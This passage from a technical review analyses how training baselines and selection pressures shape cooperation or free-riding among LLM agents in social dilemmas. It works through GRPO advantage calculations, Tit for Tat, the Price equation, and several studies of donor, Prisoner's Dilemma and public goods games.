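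((n − 1)/n) ∇<sub>i</sub> E[r<sub>i</sub> − (1/(n − 1)) Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> r<sub>j</sub>],

where ∇<sub>i</sub> means the direction in agent *i*'s weights that raises the quantity fastest. The quantity in brackets is the agent's relative payoff. The agent therefore learns to lower the others' rewards as well as to raise its own, even though the program never copies or removes an agent.

In the four-player public goods game with multiplier m, contributing changes a player's own score by m/4 − 1 and the group's average by (m − 1)/4. If the program compares the four players in one round, contributing changes the player's advantage by

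(m/4 − 1) − (m − 1)/4 = −0.75.

The multiplier cancels out. The next table contrasts this with a program that runs four separate rounds and compares one player's results across them. All figures leave out the division by s.

| Multiplier | Change in own score from contributing | Change in advantage, separate rounds | Change in advantage, same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
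| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +0.188 | −0.75 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +0.750 | −0.75 |

With a multiplier of 8, a player earns an extra point by contributing, whatever the others do, but a comparison within the round still teaches it to keep its unit. Dividing by s complicates the exact formula, because s also depends on what the players did. It doesn't change the sign of any advantage, so free-riders still get positive advantages and contributors get negative ones.

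Giving all four players the same network doesn't solve the problem, because the program then adds up four updates that each make the network less likely to contribute. When everyone contributes, all the advantages are zero, so there is no update to offset the effect of a player occasionally trying to keep its unit.

Comparing players across many rounds weakens the effect, just as a larger selection pool does. With eight rounds of four players, each player's reward is compared with 31 others, and the player can influence only three of them. Contributing then benefits a player if the multiplier exceeds 4.43, compared with 4 for a player that maximises its own score.

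A designer can avoid the problem by comparing each agent with itself across independent runs. *M²GRPO* (2026) does this for simulated underwater robots that pursue a target together. It runs parallel copies of the environment and subtracts each robot's average result across the copies from its result in each one. *GRPO-GCC* (2025) applies GRPO to a public goods game on a grid, but it compares possible actions for one agent, so it doesn't test the effect of comparing players with one another.

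A baseline that depends only on the other agents' actions is also safe, because an agent can't raise its advantage by changing it. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) proves that learning from a difference reward is equivalent to subtracting such a baseline from the team's reward.

The argument about shared environments is a derivation. A direct test would need to change only the baseline. For example, players could learn from their own scores in a public goods game with a multiplier of 5. If the derivation is right, they should learn to contribute when the program compares scores from separate rounds, and to keep their units when it compares the scores of players in the same round.

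*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in two-player social dilemmas and varied the reward itself. Agents trained with GRPO on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated, while those trained on their own rewards tried to exploit others. This result doesn't show that the baseline matters, because an agent can learn to exploit others just by maximising its own reward.

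### Team rewards and silence

Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing whole teams with one another. In their number-sharing task, a team that failed got nothing, and a team that succeeded got 1 point minus up to 0.25, depending on how much of its text allowance it had used. They rewarded the team's best result instead of the average of its members' results, because an average would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately.

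Teams trained with the team reward solved 93 per cent of new problems, while teams that learned by imitating successful teams solved only 35 per cent. At the start of training, about half of the teams had a member that never sent its number. By the end of training with the team reward, about 80 per cent of teams had settled on each member sending its number to everyone exactly once. These agents had trained in teams of four, but in teams of twelve they still did better than agents trained by imitation or with individual rewards. All methods struggled with teams of sixteen.

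Jha and colleagues describe the silence that developed under individual rewards as a social dilemma similar to a public goods game, because every agent would have been more likely to succeed if all of them had shared their numbers.

Comparing agents with each other may have added to the difficulty. Under individual rewards, the program calculated advantages across all 32 agents working on the same problem, in eight teams of four. Suppose one agent's message allows its three teammates to submit the correct list. Ignoring the penalty for text, the sender's reward stays the same but the average of the 32 rewards rises by 3/32, or about 0.09, so the sender's advantage before scaling falls by that amount. This could matter because sending a number otherwise reduces an agent's reward very little, but the experiment can't show how much it mattered because it changed the reward and the comparison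 together.

Jha and colleagues say there was no such conflict in the maze task, where individual rewards did about as well as the team reward. But the search ended when one agent reached the exit, and only that agent earned an individual reward, so the task was partly a race. Agents may have kept sharing information because they had started from demonstrations in which explorers reported dead ends to one another. Disabling messages under the team reward lowered success by 19 percentage points, so communication was useful.

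### Agents with different jobs

Comparing independent runs doesn't settle how to calculate the average when agents do different jobs. A team that answers questions might call its search agent only when it is unsure, so the search agent takes part in more of the failures. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a program uses one average for all the agents in such a team.

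Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a question. It doesn't use the search agent in four of them, and all four succeed. It calls the search agent once in each of the other four, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the search agent gets an advantage of 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for each failure. Its average advantage is −0.58, even though it may have performed as well as possible on difficult attempts.

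A constant shift like this adds no bias to the expected update, but it makes individual updates larger and noisier. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of agent *k*'s update is roughly proportional to

(σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> + (μ<sub>k</sub> − μ)<sup>2</sup>) / σ<sup>2</sup>,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over all attempts, and μ<sub>k</sub> and σ<sub>k</sub> are the same figures for the steps in which agent *k* acted. In the example, this factor is 1.67 for the search agent. Their method, Dr. MAS, uses μ<sub>k</sub> and σ<sub>k</sub> to calculate each agent's advantages, which brings the factor down to 1. The search agent then gets 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

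This is like giving goalkeepers and strikers separate populations, since the method compares each agent only with others doing the same job. All the agents still learn from the team's result, so the method doesn't reward them for outperforming their teammates.

Feng and colleagues tested it on a two-agent team for mathematics and a three-agent team that searched for answers to questions. The agents in a team either shared one model or each had their own. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over 16 attempts per question.

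| Task and model | Sharing | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | One model | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Separate models | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | One model | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Separate models | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | One model | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Separate models | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | One model | 41.5 | 42.5 |
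| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate models | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS did better than ordinary GRPO in all eight settings. The paper's main reported gain for search, 15.2 per cent, is relative to GRPO's average score, and about three quarters of it comes from the last row. In that setting, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned to stop calling its search agent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to unstable updates. In the other three search settings, the gain averaged less than 2 percentage points.

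*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) also calculates advantages separately for each role, using eight independent runs of the whole team per problem. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) objects that comparing runs this way is poorly defined for agents that act late in a run. If one agent writes a solution and another turns it into code, the second agent receives a different solution in each run, so it may get a low advantage because its teammate made a mistake.

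This makes learning noisier, but it doesn't create an incentive to harm teammates, because an agent's action in one run can't affect the results of the others. The paper compares results across the whole training batch instead of relying on a few runs that began with the same prompt. But Feng and colleagues' analysis suggests that a batch-wide average can also work poorly for some agents if their typical rewards differ from those of others in the batch.

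## Cooperation among agents that compete to be copied

An agent that helps a rival loses ground to that rival, but two agents that help each other can both gain ground on the rest of their selection pool. Suppose ten agents score 10 points each, and two of them then help each other and raise their scores to 12. The pool's total score is now 104, so under proportionate selection each ally leaves an average of 10 × 12 / 104 = 1.15 copies, and each of the other eight leaves 0.96. The total number of copies is still ten, so the allies' gain comes from the other eight agents.

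In a pool of two, there are no outsiders. Both agents score 12 and each expects one copy, just as when both scored 10. In a larger pool, each agent also expects one copy once every agent has joined the alliance.

| Allies in a pool of ten | Ally's fitness | Outsider's fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.154 | 0.962 |
| 5 | 1.091 | 0.909 |
| 9 | 1.017 | 0.847 |
| 10 | 1.000 | – |

On average, an ally gets 1.2 times as many copies as an outsider, however many allies there are. If copies of allies also help one another, the alliance tends to spread until it fills the pool. Helping then no longer earns the allies extra copies, but the pool scores 120 points instead of 100.

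Alliances are easy to exploit, though. Suppose helping costs an agent 1 point and gives its ally 3. An agent that accepts help without returning it scores 13 and leaves its ally with 9, so it is copied 1.27 times on average and its ally 0.88 times. Selection then favours agents that don't help, as it did in the public goods game. An alliance can last only if its members mostly help those who help them. Assortment makes this happen by grouping agents of the same type. Agents that meet repeatedly can also do it themselves, by basing each move on the other's earlier moves.

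### How reciprocators gain copies

The second solution is reciprocity, and Tit for Tat is the best-known example. In a single match, Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it can't collect the 5 points for a lone defection more often than its opponent does. Its advantage comes from matches in which both players cooperate.

Suppose a pool contains two Tit for Tat players and eight agents that always defect. Every agent plays each of the others for 151 rounds, the length of Axelrod's games. The two Tit for Tat players earn 453 points each when they meet. A defector beats Tit for Tat by 155 to 150, because it gains 5 points in the first round and both players defect from then on. Two defectors earn 151 each.

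| | Tit for Tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Total score from nine matches | 1,653 | 1,367 |
| Fitness | 1.16 | 0.96 |

Tit for Tat loses eight of its nine matches and draws the other, but it still leaves more copies than any defector. In a pool of only one Tit for Tat player and one defector, the defector would win by 5 points and leave more copies.

The two Tit for Tat players also need matches of more than eight rounds to lead. Over n rounds, each of them scores 11n − 8 points and each defector scores 9n + 8. A single Tit for Tat player among nine defectors falls behind however long the matches last, because it has nobody to cooperate with.

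### Axelrod's evolved strategies

Axelrod ran his first experiment, with eight fixed opponents, 40 times. Most runs produced strategies that closely resembled Tit for Tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit for Tat 95 per cent of the time. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, retaliated against an unprovoked defection and resumed cooperating after the other player did.

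In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy did substantially better than Tit for Tat, scoring at least 450 points compared with 428. These strategies defected on the first move and used the opponent's response to work out whether they could exploit it. They exploited one of the eight opponents and returned to cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that they would do well elsewhere. The eight opponents were not competing to be copied, so exploiting them never made them rarer. In a population where exploited strategies could die out, the exploiters would gradually lose their source of extra points.

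Axelrod's first experiment is weak evidence about cooperation between competitors because the strategies played fixed opponents, so cooperating never helped a rival. His second experiment, in which the strategies played one another, is a better test because every partner was also a rival. He describes an early fall in cooperation and a later recovery as the pattern across all ten runs, but he shows only one typical run and doesn't say how many runs recovered or how fully.

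Selection probably caused the recovery. The strategies began as random strings of C and D, and mutation could change either letter into the other, so neither the starting population nor mutation favoured reciprocity.

Mistakes make reciprocity harder to sustain, because one accidental defection can start a series of retaliations. In the standard simulation in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, agents made the wrong move 2 per cent of the time, and average cooperation was 81 per cent. Cooperation collapsed when the error rate rose above about 15 per cent. Strategies that remember two rounds made up 61 per cent of the final population. One such strategy, Tit for Two Tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake does less damage.

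### Telling selection from habit and biased rewriting

Populations of language models can cooperate for two reasons that did not apply to Axelrod's random strings. Their training may lead them to cooperate before selection begins. If a model writes the next generation's prompts or strategies, it may also rewrite them in ways that favour cooperation.

The Price equation separates selection from rewriting. If average fitness is 1, the share of cooperators changes by

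Δp = Cov(w<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>) + average of w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>,

where x<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for anyone else, and d<sub>i</sub> is the average difference between agent *i*'s copies and agent *i* itself. The first term measures selection and the second measures rewriting.

In the earlier example of two teams in the public goods game, individual selection lowered the share of contributors from 50 to 41.7 per cent. Suppose a language model then rewrites every copy and turns one in five free-riders into contributors. The share rises to 53.3 per cent, so cooperation appears to be evolving even though selection works against it. If the program kept the rewriting but picked parents at random, the share would rise to 60 per cent. Comparing the two results shows that selection lowered the share by 6.7 percentage points.

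*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes a control of this kind. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, the agents solved an arithmetic problem. One market fined them for wrong answers, and another charged them for every output token. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral condition without payments, the program removed two random agents per round and chose parents at random. Each condition had ten runs.

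| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy in the neutral populations rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as in the market with fines. The rise was not statistically significant, but it could mean that the model tends to write prompts that encourage careful work. It may also overstate how much rewriting raised accuracy in the market with fines, because the program replaced only 0.74 agents per round there on average.

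Selection caused the fall in accuracy in the other market, because accuracy didn't fall in the neutral populations. Selection favoured short answers, which tended to be less accurate, although nothing in that market penalised accuracy directly. The agents didn't know about the payments and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this.

The experiment shows why a change over several generations is weak evidence of selection when a language model writes the copies. It doesn't measure cooperation, because these agents worked alone.

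### A donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied reciprocity between agents that never met the same partner twice. Twelve agents each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired them at random and made one agent in each pair the donor. The donor could give up any amount, and the recipient received double that amount. Before deciding, the donor saw the recipient's resources and some of its past behaviour.

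This arrangement allows indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps others because it will then be more likely to receive help from someone else. In a standard model, agents help those with a good enough record of helping. This can keep out free-riders if

qb > c,

where b is the benefit of a donation, c is its cost and q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. When donations double, donors need to know the record more than half the time. The rule is still vulnerable to agents that help everyone. They do as well as the others while everyone cooperates, but if they become common, free-riders can return because few agents refuse to help them.

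After each game, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude populations developed increasingly elaborate strategies for punishing free-riders, which included checking how a recipient's own partners had behaved. GPT-4o populations became less trusting. Letting agents spend resources to punish others raised scores only in the Claude populations. Results differed between runs of the same model.

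All the agents in a population used the same model, so selection could not replace one model with another. The differences between models must therefore come from their tendencies or from how they wrote new strategies. Selection may have helped cooperation grow in the Claude populations, because a donor gains from giving when other agents reward it. But the experiment had no neutral condition, so the growth could also have come from how Claude rewrote the strategies. One test would be to choose the six survivors at random and see whether cooperation still grows.

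*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, which studies gossip between language models, points out another limit of Vallinder and Hughes's work. Their program gave the agents a central record of how others had behaved, so the agents didn't have to spread reputations themselves.

### Two players and 1,000 rounds

Selection is easier to isolate if models write all the strategies beforehand. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He used three prompt styles with each model and collected 25 strategies of each type for each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. A model from the same company as the one that wrote the strategy then turned it into code.

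Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. A population of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process, which repeatedly copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and replaces a random agent with the copy. The process stops when one type has taken over. Without selection, each of the original 12 agents is equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population, so the exact baseline for a type's chance of taking over is its starting share.

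| Starting numbers (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Wrong moves | Aggressive takeovers expected without selection | Aggressive takeovers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | None | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8, 2, 2 | None | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

The last column gives the range across the 12 combinations, each with 500 runs. Without errors, selection worked against aggression in all 12. With errors, aggressive takeovers became more common and exceeded the baseline in some combinations.

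Reciprocity succeeded because, as with Tit for Tat, defectors won their matches against cooperators only narrowly and missed the much larger gains from mutual cooperation. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies averaged 3 points per round against one another. Against aggressive strategies they averaged 1.074, while the aggressive ones averaged 1.079.

The models' habits and the prompts still affected which strategies were available for selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another 41 per cent of the time. With an even start and no errors, aggressive takeovers rose from 2 to 23 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its own strategies. The results also depend on a single set of strategies for each combination.

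### Groups of 4 and 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with similar methods. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for three games under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction. In a simulation, 512 users then each chose a model and an instruction, and their agents played 20-round games in random groups of 4 or 64.

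After four games, each user compared scores with a random other user and copied that user's choice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(s<sub>j</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>))),

where s<sub>i</sub> is the user's own score and s<sub>j</sub> is the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The main experiment used β = 1, so even the largest possible lead raised the chance of copying only from 50 to 73 per cent. The table shows averages from the end of 100 runs of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 for the lowest possible group total to 100 for the highest.

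| Game | Group size | Users choosing Collective | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91 |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15 |

No model rewrote strategies during the simulation, so biased rewriting can't explain these results. Random changes favoured neither instruction, so without selection each would average 50 per cent. Selection therefore worked against the Collective instruction in five of the six cases. When the researchers made selection stronger, the share of Collective users generally fell further.

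The models' behaviour explains much of the difference in welfare. In the shared-resource game with groups of four, 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the Selfish and Collective instructions. Gemini's Selfish strategies also preserved the resource in small groups. Stronger selection in these groups reduced the share of Collective users but raised welfare, because more users switched to Gemini.

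The researchers attribute the survival of Collective users in small groups to group selection, since some groups of four consist entirely of them and do very well. This can't be the whole explanation in the public goods game, because free-riders still spread under individual selection when groups of four are random and contributions are unconditional. Reciprocity probably helped, because many Collective strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round.

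The public goods game doubled what players contributed at both group sizes, so a contributor got back 0.5 of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having more players from the effect of a lower return on contributing.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes that his results seem to conflict with this study and suggests that the selection process or population size might explain why. The number of players per game is another likely reason. In a two-player match, an agent can punish a defector without harming anyone else. In the group games, agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out a defector, and withholding a contribution hurt everyone. In a group of 64, one defector also changes the count too little to trigger most conditional strategies.

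GPT-5.4 Mini was tested in both studies. In the two-player game, it had the highest rate of cooperative takeovers, at 70 per cent. In groups of 64, its Selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. The same model can therefore appear highly cooperative or highly selfish, depending on the game and the instructions.

### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

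A designer can also change the rules so that cooperation earns more. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways to do this with six models, each instructed to maximise its own points. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other social dilemmas, under these arrangements:

- With repetition, the same players met again after each round with a probability of 0.8.
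- With reputation, players changed partners but saw their new partner's recent history.
- With mediation, players could let a mediator choose their moves, according to a plan that everyone could see.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The researchers then calculated how a population starting with equal shares of the six models would change over 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

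| Mechanism | Equal shares of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.227 | Not tested |

None of the models learned or rewrote anything, so selection could only change the mix of models. It reinforced whichever behaviour scored best under the rules. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, it removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that handled the mechanism badly, and the remaining ones cooperated almost all the time.

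The models' habits still mattered, because selection can't spread a behaviour that no model tries. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among self-interested players, although the proof for reputation requires information about earlier partners. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium, so a population that starts with only defectors could stay that way.

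Contracts can make cooperation spread in a pool of two agents, which reciprocity cannot do. In this study's Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector earns 3 points and its partner earns 0. Suppose a contract makes the defector transfer 2 points to its partner. The defector then ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so a program that compares only these two agents copies the cooperator. The transfer changes the gap by twice its size because it lowers one score and raises the other. The CoopEval calculation used a large population, so it didn't test this case.

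Differences in setup may explain why reputation had weak results in CoopEval when Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in the donor game. In CoopEval, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so they were not rewarding cooperation. The donor game gave agents ten generations to read and improve on successful strategies, while CoopEval didn't test reputation under selection. CoopEval's populations also mixed different models, which may have made it harder to develop shared rules about whom to help.

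### Where the results come from

The five studies differ in what could change from one generation to the next, so we can learn different things about selection from their results.

| Study | What could change | Comparison without selection | Most likely cause of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies, rewritten by the model | None | Habits or rewriting for differences between models; unclear for changes over time |
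| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Mix of models and instructions | 50% Collective, from symmetry | Selection acting on the models' habits |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Mix of six models | Equal starting shares | Selection acting on habits, in a direction set by the mechanism |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Mix of three types of strategy | Starting shares | Selection acting on habits, with errors helping aggression |
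| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | Prompts, rewritten by the model | Neutral populations | Selection, probably with some help from rewriting when accuracy rose |

Results also differ on which models cooperate best. GPT-4o came last in the donor game, but a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar compared. He found that the company behind a model was the strongest predictor of the outcome, but the two Google models also differed from each other. With the simplest prompt, an even start and no errors, aggressive strategies took over in 2 per cent of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

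Agents that are willing to cooperate may still be unable to sustain cooperation under selection. In CoopEval's one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the newer models almost always defected. Yet GPT-4o did worst under selection, because it often cooperated with partners that gave nothing back. When the games added repetition, mediation or contracts, the newer models cooperated far more, because cooperating then raised their own scores.

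Pool size may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Huynh and colleagues found that the model that came first in a pool of 6 was different from the one that came first in a pool of 30. The donor game and the Moran process used pools of 12, the study of group games used 512, and CoopEval's equations assume a population so large that no single agent affects the average.
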